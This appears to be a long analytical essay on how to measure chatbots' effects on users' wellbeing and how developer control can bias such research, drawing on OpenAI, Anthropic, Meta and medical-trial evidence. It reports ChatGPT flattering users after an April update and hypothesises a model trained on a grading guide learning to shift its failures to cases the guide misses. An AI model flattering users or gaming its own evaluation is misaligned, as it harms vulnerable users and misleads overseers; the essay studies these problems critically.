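OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Suppose a researcher had surveyed ChatGPT users on 1 April and 1 May. Users would have had much the same model both times, and the second survey might not have detected any effect from the few days of flattery in between. A second survey on 26 April might have recorded a lift in mood, but the researcher could have learned little from it about the effects of months of flattery. The researcher also might not have known about the update, because OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance.

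A randomised trial running through those weeks would have given more reliable, though still imperfect, results. Participants assigned to personal topics would probably have received more of the flattery than those assigned to budgeting advice. The estimated effect of personal topics would then have combined the effects of two models.

The best design for this episode would have been a short daily survey. If an outcome had jumped on 25 April and dropped back on 29 April, the update would have been the most likely cause, because few other influences would have started and stopped on those dates. News coverage could still have affected the results, because some users learned that week that the chatbot had been flattering them.

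### What happened when GPT-4o disappeared

Later changes were slower, and people noticed them more:

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Possible effect on a wellbeing survey |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default. OpenAI removes GPT-4o, then restores it for paying users after protests | Some users are upset, and free and paying users now have different choices |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces that it has retrained the default model to respond differently to distress and emotional reliance | Attached users find the chatbot more distant |
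| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Some users lose a model they had fought to keep |
| 11 March 2026 | OpenAI retires the GPT-5.1 models | Some users have to change models again |

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. If only paying customers had access and they made up 5% of users, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Some of them had become attached to the model, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate it.

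Suppose a survey in late February 2026 had found that former GPT-4o users felt worse than in January. The model may have been good for them, or it may have made them dependent, so that they were suffering from withdrawal. Either would explain the decline, but they have opposite implications for whether OpenAI should have offered the model. Following people for several more months would help, because distress from withdrawal should fade while the loss of a real benefit should last.

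By then, however, the replacement would have changed too. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is an example of reflexivity, because users' reactions to one release influenced the design of the next.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this comes to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though the groups overlap.

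The figures are useful for estimating how many people might need help. They can't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some users would have had psychosis or suicidal thoughts without it, and because a classifier's flag isn't a diagnosis.

Rare conditions are also hard to count, as OpenAI points out, because wrongly flagging even a small share of healthy users can produce as many false flags as correct ones. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier catches 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995, the published share will be 0.07%. A better classifier that still catches 4 but wrongly flags only 1 would lower the share to 0.05%, a fall of more than a quarter, even though no one's mental health had changed.

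### Training a model on the measure that grades it

Alongside these estimates, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. The company had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses. It used these guides to define undesirable replies, to teach the model, and to track the model's performance.

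A developer that knows what a bad reply looks like should train its model to avoid it, but measuring the result with the same guide will miss any harmful replies the guide doesn't cover. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies, and the guide covers 60 of them. Training removes 80% of those 60, leaving 12, and has no effect on the other 40. The developer reports an 80% improvement, but harmful replies have fallen by only 48%, from 100 to 52. The true improvement is smaller still if the model has learned to replace some of the failures the guide covers with ones it doesn't, such as a reply that recommends seeing friends but is so comforting that the user stays to chat.

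OpenAI's results give some reason to suspect such a gap. In its automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that broke the guide fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in recent real conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies.

The first two figures compare the update with the GPT-5 of August 2025, while the clinicians' figure compares it with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that the August model gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 poor replies, the August model would have given at most 75 and the October model, by the clinicians' count, 61. That would be an improvement of at most 19% between August and October. This calculation is rough because it combines different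 sets of conversations and different ways of judging them, but it shows how much the size of the improvement may depend on who is grading.

The clinicians are an imperfect check because some members of their network had written ideal answers for OpenAI, and because clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of judgements. A better check would be a panel that had no part in writing the guide and judged replies from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one. The developer would have to keep the panel's judgements out of later training.

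Retraining can also change the estimates of how many users are in distress, even if the number of people in danger stays the same. If ChatGPT starts suggesting a crisis line at the first sign of distress, some people may stop confiding in it or move to another chatbot, and the measured share would fall. If it learns to ask about suicidal thoughts more gently, more people may answer honestly, and the share would rise.

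OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. It has since described new tests that simulate long mental health conversations and has worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time. These changes are sensible, but if the company began to count users whose distress shows only across several conversations, its estimates would rise through instrument drift even if users were no more distressed than before.

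### One classifier for a year of conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who include Anthropic staff and outside researchers, avoided one of these problems by applying the same classifier to old and new conversations. Their main analysis covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated the risk of distorting the user's view of reality as severe in 0.076% of conversations.

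This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, close as they are, because OpenAI counted users and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If a typical user had ten conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could involve up to 0.76% of users. The Claude figure is also about what the chatbot might do to someone's beliefs rather than signs of illness.

The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge from the published summary. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. That figure would include a conversation that the classifier rated "severe" and a person rated "moderate". The researchers say that readers shouldn't treat the rates as precise.

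To look for trends, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations that long, so they used ones that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers used the same classifier throughout, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

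A change in who gives ratings could raise the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering. For example, if 500 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about simple mistakes and a better model halves those complaints, 10 potentially disempowering conversations go from 1% of the total to 1.3%. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their problems. The rise that Sharma and colleagues found was gradual, which counts against the new models as the only cause. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so it wasn't just a shift towards those subjects. The researchers don't attribute it to any one cause, and they can't do so from their data.

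### What a short break can measure

Withdrawal experiments, which ask people to stop using a product, avoid some of these problems because researchers choose at random who stops. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that such experiments can badly underestimate harm. They were writing mainly about social media, where depression or extremism may develop over years and a few weeks away are unlikely to reverse it.

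A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose years of chatbot use have raised someone's loneliness by 3 points on a ten-point scale, and that half of this would fade within six months of stopping. After two weeks, only about 5% has faded:

3 × (1 − 0.5^(14/182)) ≈ 0.16 points

A well-run two-week trial would find an effect of 0.16 points and fail to detect most of the harm. It might even find that quitting the chatbot made people lonelier, if they missed it during the first few days.

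Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that people who stop using a product are still affected by it while everyone else uses it. They compare a person taking a break from social media to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. The comparison fits chatbots less closely, because a chatbot isn't a place where friends gather. But if someone's friends now take their troubles to ChatGPT instead of phoning, they won't start phoning again because that person gives up ChatGPT. This is another case of interference, and it could hide a large effect on society.

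Defenders of withdrawal trials can reply that these trials correctly answer a narrower question, which is what happens to people who stop using AI now for two weeks. Someone wondering whether to take a break would want to know that. The objections also weaken some results much more than others. If a trial finds no effect, slow recovery and other people's habits could both be hiding one. But Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell when people gave up AI for two weeks, and slow recovery would make such a fall harder to detect. A more serious worry about their result is that participants knew they had stopped and may have expected to feel better.

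Researchers can also do the reverse and ask people to start using the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a pre-registered trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Without the word-game group, researchers might have mistaken an ordinary daily habit for addiction.

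*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how much the AI sought a relationship with the user. With repeated exposure, people found the AI less appealing but became more distressed at parting from it. This pattern of wanting the AI more while enjoying it less was about 4 percentage points more common, or about one extra person in 23, among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). Because the researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves, they knew exactly what they were comparing, which is rarely possible in a study of a commercial chatbot.

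The evidence on effects over a year or more is still observational. The Character.AI study in *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. A year is a more realistic period than two weeks, but participants chose how much to use the service, so something else in their lives may have caused both the heavy use and the lower wellbeing.

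### When the same question means something else

Long studies depend on asking the same question repeatedly, and people may come to understand it differently. Health researchers call this response shift. For a survey about a chatbot,

change in answers = change in the person's state + change in the standard they judge it by

Users judge a chatbot against their expectations, which an update can change. Suppose a survey asks whether the chatbot is supportive. A user who rated it 4 out of 5 before an update made it more flattering might rate the same model 3 after the developer reverses the update, having got used to more praise.

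Changing a product can change what a survey question about attachment measures. OpenAI's November 2024 survey asked how sensitive people were to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users of voice mode reported slightly more distress at such changes than other users did. Many respondents would have had to imagine losing a familiar model, while anyone who used GPT-4o until February 2026 would now answer from memory. A higher score in 2026 could mean that people had grown more attached, or only that they now knew what the loss felt like.

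People also become more willing to disclose personal matters over time. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that their trust and self-disclosure deepened as they kept using it. A user may ask how to sleep better in the first month and explain in the sixth that grief is keeping them awake. A classifier would record growing vulnerability, even though the user was grieving from the start.

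Survey researchers can partly correct for changes in respondents' standards by using an anchoring vignette. In each wave of the survey, respondents rate both themselves and the same fictional person, such as someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and sees friends once a month. If they rate this person as less dependent in the second wave, their standard has changed, and the researchers can adjust their self-ratings. Questions about behaviour, such as how many evenings respondents spent with friends last week, leave less room for interpretation. Neither method helps with the conversation records, where the developer has no fixed question to repeat and the chatbot's replies affect what people say next.

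## How much does a developer's control over research change what is found?

Nobody has measured this effect for AI developers. In medicine, where the evidence is best, manufacturer-sponsored studies report favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. A company can get results like these, and give the public a wrong overall picture, without inventing or altering any data. It can stop a study early, publish only some of its findings, choose a design that is unlikely to detect harm, fund researchers whose work already suits it, or deny outsiders access to its data.

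### The study that Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a filing in which lawyers for US school districts quote Meta's internal documents. According to those documents, people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing, and told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

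Meta replies that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in LegalReader, called Project Mercury a pilot for a larger study and said it had failed to overcome "expectation effects". Participants who have heard that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and then report that they do.

This is a reasonable objection, because people can't help knowing that they have left Facebook. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks has the same weakness. But a company can publish a flawed result and explain the flaw. Some of Meta's own staff also thought the finding was sound. One allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done. In the same year, Meta was paying for an election study in which some participants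 also gave up Facebook, so it didn't reject such experiments in general. (Expectations may distort answers about mood more than answers about politics, however.)

Outsiders can't know whether Meta would have continued if people had felt worse without Facebook. A company that looks hard for flaws only in unwelcome results can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose giving up a product really makes people 0.10 standard deviations happier, and the company runs many pilots whose results scatter around that figure with a standard error of 0.10. If it drops the less welcome half as flawed, the average of the remaining results will be

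0.10 − 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.02

or a fifth of the true effect. The company could defend each decision separately, since nearly every study has some flaw.

In August 2026, a former Meta researcher accused the company in court of suppressing and interfering with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). The allegation remains in dispute. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the school districts' claims continue (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

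These cases may also discourage companies from looking for harm, because a company that never studies harm has no findings that it could withhold or that lawyers could quote. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) describes how Meta's internal research became a liability in two trials that the company lost in March 2026. Meta had already begun to restrict its research teams after the former employee Frances Haugen became a whistleblower. Vanian points out that OpenAI and Anthropic must now ask whether funding research on how AI affects users is still in their interest.

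### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses (summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in September, wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. Anonymous sources suggested to WIRED that the company preferred to highlight good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

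OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham's departure that he wasn't against discussing hard subjects. But he wrote that "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" because OpenAI puts AI into the world. That expectation could lead a company to study harms more closely, or to hold back a finding until it has a response ready.

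Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a specific result that OpenAI refused to publish. The company has released some uncomfortable figures, including estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. Cunningham also published while at OpenAI. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, lists him as a co-author of research on how people use ChatGPT.

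Still, the way OpenAI organises its research gives the complaint some support. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. Economists who expect such a manager to dislike a paper may choose a safer question without anyone blocking their work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, described a milder problem when he left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important.

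It isn't always obvious which findings would suit an AI developer. Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would benefit it. A forecast of heavy job losses could also help a developer by making its product look powerful. So readers can't correct for a conflict of interest just by assuming the truth is worse than the developer reports.

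### Choosing a design that is likely to give a good result

Drug trials show how much a sponsor can gain by choosing the comparison. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015) examines 319 trials published in 2011 that compared treatments directly. Companies funded 182 of these trials, and those 182 included 82% of the participants. Only three of the 182 truly set rival companies' products against each other.

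Companies also used noninferiority trials more often. These test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. A new drug that cures 77% can pass if the trial is large enough to rule out a cure rate below 70%. Of 57 company-funded trials that used this design or a similar one called an equivalence trial, 55 gave the result the sponsor wanted.

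A company can have good reasons to run such a trial. A drug that works about as well as the old one may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, and companies may pay for a trial only when they expect the drug to pass. But if sponsors' drugs pass 96% of the time, doctors learn little from another pass.

AI developers face similar choices. The 28-day trial of ChatGPT, for example, had no group without the chatbot and was too short to detect effects that take years to develop. Short trials are cheaper and people are more willing to finish them, so this design doesn't mean that OpenAI was trying to avoid bad news. But a company that always chooses the convenient design will tend to miss slow harms, whatever its intentions.

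### What sponsorship does to the results of drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60% of the other studies favoured a product, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

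Poor technique doesn't seem to cause the bias. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two kinds of study randomised patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only for these standard faults would miss the bias.

Part of the difference could arise because companies sponsor trials of more promising drugs. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, reduced this problem by using comparisons within meta-analyses, each of which combines trials on a similar question. They collected results from 2,725 trials and calculated

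ratio = odds ratio in commercially funded trials / odds ratio in other trials

The comparison divides the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from independent trials. A lower odds ratio means that the treatment made a bad outcome less likely, so a result below 1 means that the funded trials found a larger benefit. For commercial funding alone, the result was 1.06, which gives no sign of exaggeration. For trials with a high risk that the funder influenced the work, it was 0.88, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.97. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of death by 20%, trials open to the funder's influence would typically find a cut of about 30%, because 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70.

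This is the closest anyone has come to answering the question for a whole field, and it suggests that control over a study matters more than who pays for it. But the evidence is not conclusive. The 0.88 comes from a preplanned subgroup analysis, and the researchers found no statistically significant exaggeration across all the trials. They call for others to confirm the result.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials funded jointly by industry and others. But the sample included only heavily cited trials, and doctors may cite a trial more because its result was favourable.

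Medicine is unusually easy to study in this way. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. Impact studies of AI are few and measure many different things, so nobody can yet calculate an equivalent of the 1.27.

The bias could be larger in AI, because a hospital can buy a drug and test it, whereas outsiders can't get a chatbot's usage records without the developer's help. It could also be smaller, because a drug company usually needs a favourable trial before it can sell its product, while a developer can release a chatbot without showing that it improves anyone's life. The developer is therefore under less pressure to produce a flattering study, but also has less reason to do a study at all. The medical evidence gives good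 reason to expect some bias in favour of sponsors, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large that bias is in AI.

### Funding researchers whose work already suits the company

A company can also change the balance of a field's findings without altering any results or changing any scientist's mind. Suppose ten honest researchers each publish two papers a year. Five run short experiments that usually find little harm, and five study long-term effects and usually find more. If the company's grants let the first five publish four papers a year each, their share of new papers rises from half to two thirds.

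*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals to find out how many had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. An author had a tie if one of these companies had employed or funded them, or if they had collaborated with its employees, within the journal's disclosure period (three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*). A paper counted as having a tie if at least one of its authors did.

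| Type of tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records show that an author had a tie | 49% |
| An author or the journal's editor had a known tie | 66% |
| Estimate including anonymous reviewers | 80% |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the most troubling result, because readers can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that met the definition.

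The 49% depends heavily on counting a paper if just one of its authors has a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, but if ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have about a 51% chance of including one (1 − 0.79³). The definition of a tie is also broad. Money from Google counts as a tie for a paper about Facebook, and so does past work with a Microsoft researcher. The journals' rules arguably require authors to disclose such links, but they are much weaker evidence of influence than a grant from the company under study.

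On the other hand, the researchers probably missed many ties. When they checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

The 80% estimate is less certain than the 49%. Of the 295 papers, 194 had a known tie through an author or editor. For the other 101, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of two anonymous reviewers had a tie. They based this on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% of whom had a tie. A simple calculation from that rate gives a 51% chance per paper (1 − 0.7²) and a total of about 83%. The team's estimate is 79.9%, with a range from 74% to 85%. Reviewers who agree to be named may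 differ from those who don't, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests who will share false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how the structure of a network affects what spreads. This pattern would fit a preference among companies for drawing attention to users' mistakes rather than to the design of their products. But the rate of ties was about average in research on mental health, where companies also have a lot to lose.

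The pattern across topics doesn't show that anyone distorted the research. Companies may change what scientists study, or they may just support scientists who were already studying something convenient. Scientists may become prominent first and attract companies afterwards. Some topics may require a company's help more than others, which would produce ties even if the company had no preference about the results. Unlike the medical studies, a list of topics can't show whether researchers with company ties reach different conclusions from independent ones on the same question. The authors acknowledge that they can't settle the cause and that future work should look for bias within topics.

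Bak-Coleman and colleagues haven't released their data because it would identify individual scientists, so other researchers will find the results hard to check. Although they criticise industry influence, they have links to industry themselves, which they disclose in detail. One of them worked on a project with a Meta grant in 2018, and two belong to a research centre that has received money from Microsoft.

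### Independence by permission

In 2009, David Lazer and other social scientists warned that "a privileged set of academic researchers" might control private data and publish papers that nobody could check. Lazer later co-wrote a paper on the 2020 Facebook feed experiment, in which academics tried to stay independent while working with data that only Meta could see.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He watched about 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews with the academics and Meta's staff. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained who controlled each part of the work:

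| Part of the project | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Methods, interpretation and final wording | The academics, after discussion with Meta's researchers |
| Money | Meta paid for the study, but the academics took none of it |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta. The academics could check the code and watch analyses on a shared screen |
| Changes to participants' feeds | Meta, which ruled out new kinds of intervention that the academics suggested |
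| Privacy and legal objections | Meta, which could refuse a request on either ground |
| Order of the papers | Both sides, with Meta guiding the discussion |

Wagner judged the studies to be rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, but he concluded that the project should not be a model for future work because its independence was "by permission".

One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another team in the project was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything else. Academics can't ask precise questions about company data they don't know exists.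 The same problem may help explain why a paper on Facebook's feed didn't mention the emergency changes to it.

The order of publication also helped Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to find the smallest effects. The first headlines therefore suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. This order could be explained innocently, as the experiments were the quickest papers to analyse and the most likely to interest a leading journal. The academics agreed to the plan, but they could have started with a broad description of what people see on Facebook, which would have taken longer and might have been less flattering.

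Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, then said that the papers added to evidence that key features of the company's platforms don't, by themselves, cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected, and Wagner agreed with the journal because the claim went beyond what the papers had shown. The academics had at least persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers were published.

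The academics have a good defence for taking part. Wagner accepts that in 2020 they could not have run these experiments except on Meta's terms. They had the final say on how to analyse the data and what to write, and several were long-standing critics of social media companies.

That argument justifies their decision, but it doesn't make the arrangement a good one to copy. Meta chose the country and the period, drew the academics from a network it already knew, and could decline to repeat the project. The safeguards were also expensive. These academics could turn down Meta's money because their universities could pay for research assistants and a separate publicity team, which many researchers in other countries couldn't afford.

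### Who reports on AI's social impacts?

Most of the evidence on AI developers themselves concerns what they report when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 186 such reports and 248 later sources on how well each covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Most of the later sources came entirely from outsiders.

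Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and that their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues collected much of the outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject, but included developers' reports even if they didn't mention the subject. The decline in developers' own coverage is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

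Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said they gave these disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or satisfied a legal requirement. Such neglect leaves gaps in the evidence even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it gives worse answers to some groups of people. But nobody can work out from its answers where all its training data came from, how much energy its training used, or what the developer paid the people who labelled the data.

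The study excludes effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality or employment, because they depend on how people use a model after its release. Outsiders can study some of these effects with surveys and payroll records, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for young workers. But to connect the effects to a particular model, researchers usually need to know who used it and when, and the developer holds those records.

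## What can pre-registration fix?

Pre-registration can stop a developer from changing what a study tests after the results come in, but not from choosing a convenient question beforehand. It also doesn't keep the product the same while the study runs, though a public register of product changes would help with that.

### What researchers commit to

To pre-register a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated registry before they see the data. Each commitment blocks a particular way of producing a misleading result:

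| Fixed in advance | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Presenting a surprise as something the researchers predicted |
| Outcome | Measuring ten things and reporting the one that improved |
| Sample | Picking the country, age group or weeks with the best result |
| Exclusions | Dropping the participants who spoil the result |
| Analysis | Trying several statistical models and keeping the most favourable |
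| Stopping rule | Checking the data repeatedly and stopping at a good moment |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the product had no effect. If a chatbot affects none of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checking a single outcome five times as the data arrive, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Researchers who pre-register can still explore their data, but readers can tell which findings came from planned analyses.

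In a registered report, researchers go beyond pre-registration by sending a journal their introduction and methods before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers therefore have little reason to hide a dull result or make it look better. Reviewers can also object to a weak design, such as a trial with no group of non-users, while there is still time to change it.

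### Did registration reduce positive results?

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. None of those 30 had been registered before publication. All 25 later trials had been, and only 2 (8%) showed a benefit.

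Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the 2 successful trials are among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so registration can't have shaped their original designs, although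 it could still have committed them to a main outcome before the results were known.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may come from what researchers choose to test. *Registered Reports* recommends the format for repeating earlier studies, and researchers may repeat a study because they doubt its findings.

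Even so, the 96% is hard to believe. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 80% would succeed. Some failures must be left out of the ordinary papers or turned into successes. Pre-registration without a journal's promise to publish may do less to prevent this. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of pre-registered psychology papers, including some registered reports, and in 79% of papers that weren't pre-registered.

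### A Facebook result that missed its threshold

Researchers must also decide in advance how strong the evidence has to be. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave one of the two platforms. The study was part of the same Meta project as the feed experiment. Of 19,857 Facebook users, a random 27% were paid to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest for one week. The researchers registered their plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts.

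Researchers scored a vote for Trump as +1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with a p-value of 0.015. That would normally count as significant, but the pre-registered plan required a q-value below 0.05, and the q-value was 0.076.

A q-value allows for the number of results a study tests. This one had eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, or 16 results. If neither platform affected anything and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 56%. The usual correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates, roughly,

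q = p × number of tests / rank

The Trump result ranked third, behind the falls in political participation on Facebook and Instagram, so q ≈ 0.015 × 16 / 3 = 0.08. The refined version the researchers used gives 0.076. If they had accepted this result and the two ranked above it as real, they should have expected about 7.6% of those findings to be false.

The correction was legitimate because the researchers had committed to it before they saw any results. Participants' opinions of Trump gave another reason for caution. They barely changed, and the researchers calculated that a change that small would normally go with a fall of about 0.008 in the vote score, not 0.026. But missing the threshold doesn't show that Facebook had no effect. The confidence interval ran from −0.046 to −0.005, and the researchers write in the abstract that leaving Facebook may have reduced Trump's net votes.

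The size of the effect is easy to misread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call it a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. A fall of 0.026 would occur if 2.6% of all participants stayed at home instead of voting for Trump, or if 1.3% switched from Trump to Biden. (The original paper gives these as percentages of Trump voters, but the average covers everyone in the study.)

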